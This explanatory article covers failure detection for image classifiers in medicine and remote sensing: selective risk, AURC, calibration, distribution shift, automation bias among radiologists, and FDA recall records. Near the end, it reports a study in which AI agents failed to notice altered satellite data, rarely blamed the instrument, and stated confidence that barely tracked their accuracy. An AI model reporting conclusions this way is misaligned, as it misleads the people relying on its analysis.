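# Detecting the errors of AI classifiers in medical imaging and remote sensing

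## What is a silent error, and what does a failure detector do?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. In medicine, researchers build classifiers to detect signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays or diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye. In remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft, a classifier may label a scene as forest, pasture, river or housing. All classifiers make mistakes, and many look exactly like correct results. A *failure detector* is a second component, attached to the classifier, that estimates whether its answer for each image is wrong, so that a person can check the doubtful images and the rest can be accepted without review.

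### How a classifier arrives at an answer

Most current classifiers are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic whose internal numbers a developer has adjusted, by training, until the outputs match the known classes of a large set of example images. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write down the last part of the chain. The network reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, 768 of them in one widely used design. Its final layer takes a weighted sum of the features for every class on the list, which gives each class a raw score, or *logit*. A formula called *softmax* then turns the logits into class probabilities:

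pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and n is the number of classes. Each pₖ lies between 0 and 1, and the pₖ add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest pₖ.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested failure detectors on tasks that included classifying breast ultrasound scans as normal, benign tumour or malignant tumour. If the logits for a scan were 4 for benign, 1 for malignant and 0 for normal, their exponentials would be 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Softmax divides each exponential by that sum, giving 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the classifier would answer "benign tumour".

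The procedure doesn't check whether the tumour really is benign. If it is malignant, the classifier can still return the same label, possibly with the same 94% beside it. The classifier also can't decline to answer, because softmax divides all the probability among the classes on the list and leaves none for "something else" or "too blurred to tell". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. It has to label the airplane a cat or a dog, and it may do so with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs.

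Chest X-ray classifiers often give each finding its own probability of being present, because one radiograph can show several findings at once. A cut-off then turns each probability into a yes-or-no flag. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two such networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false, depending on the network and the site, but they had the same form as the true ones.

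### The answer-or-refer rule

A *misclassification*, or error for short, is a wrong class that a classifier assigns to an image. A *silent error* is a misclassification that reaches the user without a warning; many papers call it a "silent failure". If a classifier has no failure detector, all its errors are silent. If it has one, a silent error occurs only when the classifier assigns the wrong class and the detector doesn't flag it, which is how *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) describes the problem.

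The detector works in two steps. It first gives the answer a *confidence score*, a number that should be low when the answer is likely to be wrong. The simplest choice is the largest softmax probability itself, 0.936 for the ultrasound scan above, though developers have devised many others. It then compares the score with a fixed *threshold*. Write x for the image, m(x) for the classifier's answer, g(x) for the confidence score and τ for the threshold. The rule is:

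**answer m(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, otherwise refer.**

*Referral* means withholding the answer and passing the image to a person or to another test. In this notation, a silent error is an image for which m(x) is wrong and g(x) ≥ τ. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) and most of the field use the same notation. The detector cannot replace a wrong class with a better one, so someone still has to read each referred image.

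Two figures describe what the rule achieves at a given threshold. *Coverage* is the share of images that the classifier answers itself. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those images:

coverage = images with g(x) ≥ τ / all images

selective risk = wrong answers with g(x) ≥ τ / images with g(x) ≥ τ

Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 images wrong, an error rate of 5%. A detector refers 1,000 of the images, and 300 of these are errors.

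| | Answered | Referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 8,800 | 700 | 9,500 |
| Classifier wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 90%. Of the 9,000 answers accepted without review, 200 are silent errors, so selective risk is 200/9,000, or 2.2%. The detector catches 60% of the errors but also raises 700 false alarms, which are correct answers that a person now has to check. Referring 1,000 images at random would catch about 50 errors and leave about 450 among the other 9,000, so selective risk would still be 5%. A perfect detector would refer only the 500 errors.

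False alarms also make up much of the review work in practice. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) covers a related task, in which software outlines the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, and a detector looks for badly drawn outlines. The best setting caught about 92% of the failures. Out of 100 scans, it would send about 35 to a clinician, of which roughly 15 would be true failures and 20 would be false alarms.

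Anyone running such a system can measure its coverage immediately by counting referrals. Measuring selective risk requires knowing which answers were wrong, but Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that the images a classifier receives in use come without true labels. Developers therefore measure selective risk on a test set that experts have already labelled, and rely on later images resembling those in the test set.

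Jaeger and colleagues mention two typical instructions for choosing the threshold τ: refer no more than 20% of cases, or refer enough that at most 5% of the remaining answers are wrong. Raising τ usually lowers selective risk and never increases coverage. How much selective risk falls for a given loss of coverage depends on the detector, and a single threshold shows only one point on this trade-off.

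### Judging a detector at every threshold

Ranking the images from the highest confidence score to the lowest, and letting the classifier answer one more at a time, shows the full trade-off between how many images it answers and how many it gets wrong. In the ten cases below, the errors rank third, eighth and tenth.

| Rank by confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
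| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The *risk-coverage curve* plots these points with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. The risk is zero up to 20% coverage, then jumps to 33% at the third-ranked answer, which is a confident error. It falls to 14% as correct answers are added, then rises, with one small dip, to 30%. At full coverage, the risk always equals the classifier's error rate without a detector.

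The *AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that, for a finite test set, this can be read as the plain average of the selective risks at each step. The AURC here is 0.187, the average of the ten figures in the last column. If the three errors had been ranked last, it would have been 0.065, the lowest value possible with three errors in ten cases. A detector that ranked the cases at random would score 0.30 on average.

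The *AUROC for failures* measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. (The plain AUROC, common in medical papers, measures how well a classifier separates patients with a disease from patients without it. It doesn't directly measure how well confidence scores separate correct answers from errors.) Seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The error in third place has two correct answers above it, the one in eighth place has six, and the one in tenth has all seven. So 15 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC for failures of 0.71.

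Real curves can be much flatter than one would like. Chapagai and colleagues used a simple confidence score, the distance between a network's output and its cut-off, to rank that network's flags from the Hanoi hospitals. Of all the flags, 56.6% were false, compared with 42.1% of the more confident half.

Researchers disagree about which measure to trust. Bernhardt and colleagues compare confidence scores by the AUROC for failures. They avoid risk-coverage curves because a more accurate classifier has a lower curve even if its score is no better at picking out errors. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under that curve (AURC) because it includes the classifier's accuracy. Some detectors alter the classifier during training, and one that made the classifier worse could add errors that are easy to spot, which would raise the AUROC for failures but leave the user with a poorer system. Jaeger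 and colleagues found a case in which the two measures favored different detectors. On two standard sets of small photographs, a trained add-on called ConfidNet had been reported to rank errors better than a rival that averages many slightly perturbed runs of the network. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the rival had the better AURC. It therefore seems sensible to use the AUROC for failures when comparing detectors on one unchanged classifier, and a measure that also counts the classifier's errors when a hospital is choosing between complete systems.

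*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. In the ten cases, moving the error in eighth place up to sixth raises the AURC from 0.187 to 0.217. Moving the error in third place up to first raises it from 0.187 to 0.337, five times the increase, although either move lowers the AUROC for failures to the same 0.62. The AURC rises more in the second case because selective risk is divided by the number of images answered so far, so an error in first place makes the risk 100% at the first step.

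Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of silent errors by all images, rather than by only the answered ones, and averaging the result. In the ten cases, their measure rises from 0.12 to 0.14 under either move. AURC's heavier weighting of confident errors is defensible, because no workable threshold will catch an error made with the utmost confidence. But when two AURC figures differ, a few such errors may account for most of the difference.

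### Ranking is not calibration

Confidence scores often look like probabilities, so we can also test whether they are accurate as probabilities. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to fuller bins. Good calibration does not guarantee that a detector can find a classifier's errors, as Bernhardt and colleagues showed with a small simulation.

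They imagined two models that give identical answers to 10,000 images. The probability that each answer is right is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Model 1 reports this probability as its confidence. Model 2 reports 0.9 plus one tenth of it, so its confidence is never below 0.9. The calibration error was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2, whose confidence averages 0.95 although only about half its answers are right. Yet the AUROC for failures was 0.82 for both, because they rank the images in the same order. A threshold of 0.5 for Model 1 therefore refers exactly the same images as a threshold of 0.95 for Model 2.

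Model 1 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for failures is still well below 1. Three in ten of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are wrong, and these have the same score as the correct ones. In an extreme case, a classifier that is right on 95% of images and assigns 95% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for failures is 0.5 because no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Bungert and colleagues therefore treat calibration and the prevention of silent failures as independent tasks.

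Calibration is still useful, mainly when a person reads the score, such as a doctor interpreting an "80%" beside a diagnosis. The answer-or-refer rule depends only on the order of the scores, so a correction that changes the scores without reordering them does not affect how well the detector works. In the benchmark that accompanied the simulation, methods reputed to be better calibrated did not consistently find more errors than the plain softmax score.

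Because only the order of the confidence scores matters, small technical faults can seriously distort the results. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that computers round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which gives many images the same top score. For one network on a set of everyday photographs, storing the probabilities with more digits raised the AUROC for failures from 0.86 to 0.95, with no change to the classifier or its answers.

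### New scanners, new regions and unfamiliar images

All these figures come from test sets, but the images a classifier receives in use may differ from those used to train and test it, a difference called *distribution shift*. Castro and colleagues describe the kinds found in medical imaging. An *acquisition shift* comes from the equipment or how it is used. In their example, researchers train a model on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, and hospitals then use it on scans from conventional 1.5-tesla machines. A *population shift* is a change in the people scanned, such as their age, and a *prevalence shift* is a change in how common each disease is. *RadEdit* (2023), a study of stress tests for medical image models, defines *manifestation shift* as a change in how the disease itself looks in the body, as when a skin-lesion classifier is given images of a cancer subtype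 that was absent from its training images.

A move between hospitals tends to bring several of these changes at once. In Chapagai and colleagues' data, an enlarged heart appeared on about 2.5% of the NIH test radiographs, 10% of those from Hanoi and 31% of those from Stanford. The median age was 48 at the NIH and 62 in the Stanford records that gave an age. Most NIH images were taken with the X-rays passing through the chest from back to front, while most Stanford images with a recorded view were taken from front to back. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas panels of radiologists had agreed on the labels for the other two sets.

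Satellite images shift with place and time. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, write that images from a single satellite vary with season, region, cloud cover and the ageing of the sensor, and that switching to another satellite or type of sensor is a larger change. To reproduce such shifts, they trained a land-cover classifier on scenes from western Europe and tested it on eastern Europe. They also trained a model to find buildings after floods, using images from Nepal, and tested it on images from the American Midwest. Finally, they removed one of ten land-cover classes, such as "sea and lake", from training and brought it back in the test. This last case is a *new-class shift*, the only one of these shifts in which the classifier cannot be right, because the true class is not on its list.

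A shift in the data can make a threshold unreliable even when the model still ranks cases well. On radiographs from Stanford, a network trained by Chapagai and colleagues still ranked those with oedema (fluid in the lungs) well above those without it. But at the cut-off they had set on NIH images, the share of oedema cases flagged fell from 42% to under 1%. That cut-off was for diagnosis, whereas Jaeger and colleagues tested thresholds for referral. They set these so that no more than 15% of the answers to a set of photographs would be wrong. The error rate stayed within that limit on new photographs of the same kind, but began to exceed it as they corrupted the images more heavily.

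A failure detector is meant to flag the images that a classifier gets wrong. This differs from *out-of-distribution detection*, a large field of research on detecting unfamiliar images, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that tells apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape absent from its training. If it answers "ape", it is correct, and referring the image to a person would waste their time. If it calls an ordinary bear an ape, a test of familiarity won't catch the error, because the image is familiar.

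Measurements also show that detecting unfamiliar images and detecting wrong answers are different tasks. Li and colleagues found that networks are much less certain about photographs showing objects of several classes than about others from the same collection, although nothing in these photographs is foreign to the collection. Conversely, when they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far their features lay from the training features, the AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Ekim and colleagues, using their own method, detected sea and lake scenes perfectly when that class was missing from training, with an AUROC of 1.00, but reached only 0.56 when the missing class was highways. Shin and Kim report that detectors designed for unfamiliar images are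 consistently worse at finding wrong answers than the largest softmax probability.

The two aims coincide for a new-class shift, since every answer is an error and every image should go to a person, but they can conflict for a new scanner or region. A detector that reacted only to unfamiliarity might refer every image from a newly connected hospital, including the large majority that the classifier gets right, and coverage there would fall to zero.

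## What harm does an unnoticed error in a medical image do?

A wrong label on a scan harms a patient only when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. Some AI systems sort or clear images by themselves, so a clinician may never look at a scan that the software has labeled normal. In other cases, a clinician sees the software's answer while reading the image, and a wrong answer changes the clinician's mind. A missed finding gives a disease time to progress, while a false finding exposes a healthy person to needless tests, treatment and worry.

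Some misclassifications do little or no harm. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) studies a classifier that sorts magnified photographs of skin lesions into seven types, four benign and three malignant. Mistaking one benign type for another may hardly change the patient's care, but calling a melanoma benign may leave a cancer untreated. The usual training method penalizes both mistakes in the same way. In a test on 1,512 images, an add-on to the classifier reduced confusions between benign and malignant lesions by about a third, but they still made up nearly 10% of all answers. The overall error rate is a poor guide to harm because it counts these errors together with the harmless ones.

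### When nobody checks the answer

Triage software sorts a hospital's queue of scans by urgency, and rule-out software removes the scans it classifies as normal. If triage software misses bleeding in the brain, the scan waits among the routine cases until a radiologist reaches it. If rule-out software misses it, a radiologist may never read the scan, and the error is discovered only when the patient gets worse. Bernhardt and colleagues see a clear need for failure detectors in such stand-alone systems.

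In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, researchers ran commercial software on chest CT scans from 990 Swedish women at high risk of lung cancer. The software correctly classed 489 scans as negative, so it could have cut the reading work by 49%. But it missed or underrated lesions in 29 cases, a false-negative rate of 14%. None of the lung cancers treated during the study was among them, and under criteria from 2025 all 29 counted as negative. Using the software to rule out scans would therefore probably have done little harm in this group. But a pilot of this size includes few cancers, and the software would be more likely to miss one in a national programme, where it would process many more scans.

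*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a missed finding from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In January 2019, a hospital patient's computer-assisted heart analysis came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the first result was wrong, and doctors made an urgent referral for cardiac catheterization. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. An unnoticed software error could likewise give a patient a false all-clear that is followed by an emergency.

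When a disease progresses more slowly, a delayed diagnosis can mean heavier treatment. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) puts the cost of two years' care for an insured American woman with breast cancer at about $97,000 if doctors find the cancer at stage I or II, and $183,000 if they find it at stage IV.

A false finding does less damage than a missed one, but false findings can be far more numerous because most people scanned for a rare disease don't have it. About 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm, a bulge in an artery of the brain that can burst. Suppose software detects 95% of aneurysms and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 19 of the 20 who have an aneurysm and 98 of the 980 who don't, so about five flags in six would be false. If no one reviews the flags, all 98 healthy people may face another scan or a risky invasive test.

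### When a clinician sees the answer

People tend to accept a machine's answer even when their own judgement would have been better, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, explain that it can cause errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when someone adopts a wrong output without checking it. Neither is new to radiology. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work on older computer-aided detection in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided.

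In the best-known experiment with AI, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right category 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

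These figures probably overstate the effect in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. The readers also had a suggestion in every case, so the drop of up to 60 points compares bad advice with good advice. Bad advice might have caused a smaller drop when compared with no advice.

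In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these spots in 19 of 30 ratings without the software, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended more follow-up MRI scans for the false findings when they used the software (21, up from 9), although they did not request invasive angiography more often.

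Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive finding, and that the radiologist must then justify disagreeing with it. The experiment focused on false alarms, so it doesn't show how often readers would overlook an aneurysm that the software had missed. But many readers assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and they worried little about misses.

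A more recent experiment tested false reassurance, but with written descriptions instead of images. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either sensible or deliberately wrong. In the malignant cases, where the wrong estimate was too low, residents in their first three years chose the right management 92% of the time with a sensible estimate and 48% with a wrong one. In the benign cases, where the wrong estimate was too high, their score fell from 76% to 48%. Wrong estimates could therefore lead these residents to miss a needed biopsy or recommend an unnecessary one.

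### How far experience protects readers

More experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in all three experiments, but the size of the advantage varied widely.

| Experiment and measure | Readers | AI right, or no AI | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms rated correctly | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
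| Kim and colleagues: "certainly no aneurysm" at a false AI finding | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct management of written cases | Years 1–3 of training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Years 4–5 of training | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the rows for Kim and colleagues, the third column gives readings without AI. In the other rows it gives readings with correct advice.

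Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that the team had not expected highly experienced radiologists to be affected. The specialists in the aneurysm experiment were not affected, but there were only three of them. The tasks may also explain part of the difference. A neuroradiologist can follow a vessel through the scan and see that a suspected bulge is a loop. The choice between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is often a matter of degree, so someone else's opinion can sway a radiologist more easily.

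Rosbach and colleagues tested a task of this second kind. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. They did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

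Wrong advice from an AI seems to reduce accuracy more among inexperienced people, while correct advice doesn't seem to help them more than others. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting radiographs, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among the students, accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

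### How often wrong advice does damage

Experiments on wrong advice need many examples of it, so their error rates are much higher than a usable product's should be. The suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the risk estimates given to the residents were wrong in about half. The total harm from a product depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how readers respond.

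*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial closer to real conditions, in which readers diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. With its help, readers corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong alone and made 32 worse, a ratio of about fifteen to one. In 12 of those 32, they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

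In the same trial, the reader's final diagnosis agreed with the AI in 93 of the 120 cases in which the AI was wrong. In 81 of those 93 cases, the reader had also been wrong without the AI. Cases that are hard for the software are often hard for people too, so human review removes fewer errors than it would if the two made their mistakes independently.

Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Radiologists in a busy department may face the same temptation, although the participants were not reading medical scans.

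Readers are sometimes more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after an AI with those who read after a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI first, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because at the chosen setting the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

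### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Evidence from devices in everyday use comes mainly from the FDA. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the agency's recall records and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance. That is roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route, which doesn't require a prospective trial on patients.

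Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, including 30 of the 692 used in radiology. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The most common reported problems were with how people used the device (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). But 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware, and the category "AI device" includes whole scanners, so some recalls will have had nothing to do with classifier errors.

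The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. Reuters reporters counted at least 1,401 such reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the agency's AI list (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labeled parts of the fetus incorrectly. It mentioned no injury, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. The most serious allegations, including two strokes, concerned a system that guides instruments during sinus surgery. The system's owner says there is no credible evidence of a link to AI.

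Neither set of records can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many images the devices have processed. The records are especially likely to miss silent errors, because people file a report only if they notice that an answer was wrong, connect it with the device and think it worth reporting. When a cancer appears a year after a clear scan, the doctor who finds it may not know that software analyzed the earlier image.

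Reporting rules further limit what is recorded. A malfunction must be reported if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but Babic and colleagues question whether a wrong prediction counts as a malfunction. Even a well-calibrated device will give an 80% chance of disease to some patients who turn out to be healthy. If a device gives an 80% chance to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty, but no single case would prove it. Babic and colleagues compare these records to crime statistics, which count arrests rather than offences.

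They also examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, neither of which reads X-rays or scans. Every report lacked the event's location, and 32% lacked its date, so nobody could have used them to spot errors clustering at one hospital. The records also contain misleading entries, such as the 2019 heart case, which is listed as an injury although an analyst made the mistake.

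### Where the errors come from

*Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025), a review by a largely European group of imaging specialists, sorts failures by whether they arise in the AI model, the technical infrastructure or the people involved. It counts even software that slows a department down as a failure. Everyone notices a crashed server, but other failures in each category can leave a wrong answer that looks normal.

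The model's errors often start with training images that leave out some kinds of patients. The review cites research in which performance fell by up to 24% when developers tested their tools on outside data. After installation, the software may have to process images that show rare diseases, foreign objects or the aftermath of surgery, or that are blurred by movement. Its accuracy can also decline over the years as equipment and patients change.

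The infrastructure has to send the right images to the right tool and the results to the right people. Most hospital image archives accept AI results in one direction only, so a referring doctor who has never learned to interpret them may open and misread them. Stogiannos and colleagues want radiologists to be able to correct the output before anyone else sees it.

People can introduce errors before a product exists, because experts have to label the training images, and a tired or inexperienced expert will label some of them wrongly. Later, a vague statement of what a tool is for can lead staff to use it on patients it was never meant for. Automation bias is another human cause of error. Researchers have been slow to document these problems. More than 75% of AI imaging studies gave no analysis of their failures, according to a survey of earlier reviews that Stogiannos and colleagues cite.

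A good average can conceal a *hidden subgroup*, a set of patients for whom the classifier does much worse than for the rest. Stogiannos and colleagues mention software for detecting major abnormalities on head CT scans. Its accuracy depended significantly on whether the patient had previously had brain surgery. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test scans come from such patients, and that a classifier is right on 60% of these scans and 98% of the others. It gets 961 of the 1,000 right. A buyer who reads "96% accurate" would not know that it misclassifies two in five scans from patients who have had brain surgery.

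Such a subgroup can arise through *shortcut learning*, in which a classifier learns to rely on something that tends to accompany a disease in the training images but isn't a sign of it. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skin-cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it. Harmless moles stand out more on pale skin, so the program calls them malignant far more often in pale patients, though its average performance over all patients may still look good. A confidence score may not reveal these errors, because the clear contrast can lead the classifier to assign "malignant" a high probability.

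### How people compare

Radiologists working without AI also make errors that go unnoticed. El Espectador, a Colombian newspaper, reports an estimated average error rate of 3–5% for people reading diagnostic images, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. This rate isn't directly comparable with the share of false flags in the three-hospital chest X-ray study, because that share leaves out the images that the software did not flag.

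People can miss large, obvious things when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Software that checks the whole image for a list of abnormalities could help radiologists catch the ones they aren't looking for, at least if its developers included them in the list.

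The software also helped readers in the aneurysm experiment. The nine radiologists missed 12% of the aneurysms when reading alone and 3% when using it. The least experienced readers went from missing 31% to missing none, but false alarms also misled them the most. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few cases that drop could be due to chance. Because an aneurysm can kill without warning, a department might reasonably accept the extra MRI scans. The readers overwhelmingly agreed that finding every aneurysm mattered far more than avoiding false alarms.

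Larger breast screening trials had similar results. Blackstone describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which screening found 29% more cancers, with no more false alarms, when AI read the mammograms first. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that AI reduced radiologists' workload by up to 44% in large screening trials, with no worse cancer detection. A hospital considering whether to reject AI because of its unnoticed errors would therefore also have to count the cancers its staff would keep missing without it.

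Combining AI software with radiologists helps a hospital less when both miss the same cases. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave El Espectador the example of software that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, only 0.5% of nodules would escape both. If the radiologists also missed every nodule that the software missed, 5% would escape, and the radiologists would find nothing that the software had not. The lung pathology trial suggests that the overlap can be large. Combining the two also creates disagreements that someone has to settle. In ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening trial, researchers replaced one of two radiologists with AI. The remaining radiologist and the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists but sent 38% more cases to arbitration.

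## What harm does an unnoticed error in a satellite or aerial image do?

A medical image usually concerns one patient, but a satellite image may cover a whole valley or town. The classifier labels every pixel or small tile, and software joins the labels into a map of flooded land or damaged buildings, for example. Mistakes on neighbouring pixels tend to occur together because they share a cause. A flood classifier may mark a whole shaded slope as flooded because a mountain's shadow is as dark as water.

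Such an error is also harder to check than one in a medical scan. A doctor who doubts a scan can often order another test. The surest test of a map is to visit the place, but it may be under water, deep in a forest or in another country. So analysts often have to compare the map instead with a second map, or with labels that people chose by looking at similar images. If the second map or the labels contain the same error, the comparison won't reveal it.

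Many people who use a map never look at the images behind it. *HASTE* (2026), which describes a platform for mapping disaster damage, mentions researchers who overlaid a damage map of Turkey on the locations of health facilities. An aid agency could use a list of damaged clinics made this way without knowing that cloud had partly hidden some of them in the images.

Scientists working with long satellite records have mistaken problems with a satellite for changes on Earth. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, recall that a satellite's decaying orbit once looked like a cooling atmosphere, and an ageing sensor like browning vegetation. They tested whether AI agents would notice such faults. Twelve agents answered questions about forests, snow and lakes from decades of raw data. The researchers then altered one satellite's data, in most cases by scaling its values up or down from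 2018 onward, and asked the same questions again. Of the answers that had been right in all three earlier runs, 53.5% became wrong. Comparing the altered data with another satellite's would have exposed every alteration, but the agents blamed the instrument in only 3.5% of the failed runs. Someone who read only the agents' conclusions would have been misled about how the forests, snow and lakes had changed.

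The agents' stated confidence was not always a useful warning of errors. Gemini 3 Flash was 25.7 percentage points less accurate on questions that required mapping something from images than on questions it could answer by calculation, but its stated confidence was only 3 points lower.

### Small error rates and rare changes

Maps often record something rare, such as the forest that loggers clear in a year, and even a very accurate classifier can make such a map misleading. Suppose loggers clear 1,000 hectares of a 100,000-hectare forest. A classifier finds all the clearing but also wrongly flags 1% of the forest still standing, or 990 hectares. The map then shows 1,990 hectares of clearing, about half of it false, although the classifier labeled 99% of the forest correctly. For the same reason, most of the cases that a classifier flags as a rare disease can be false.

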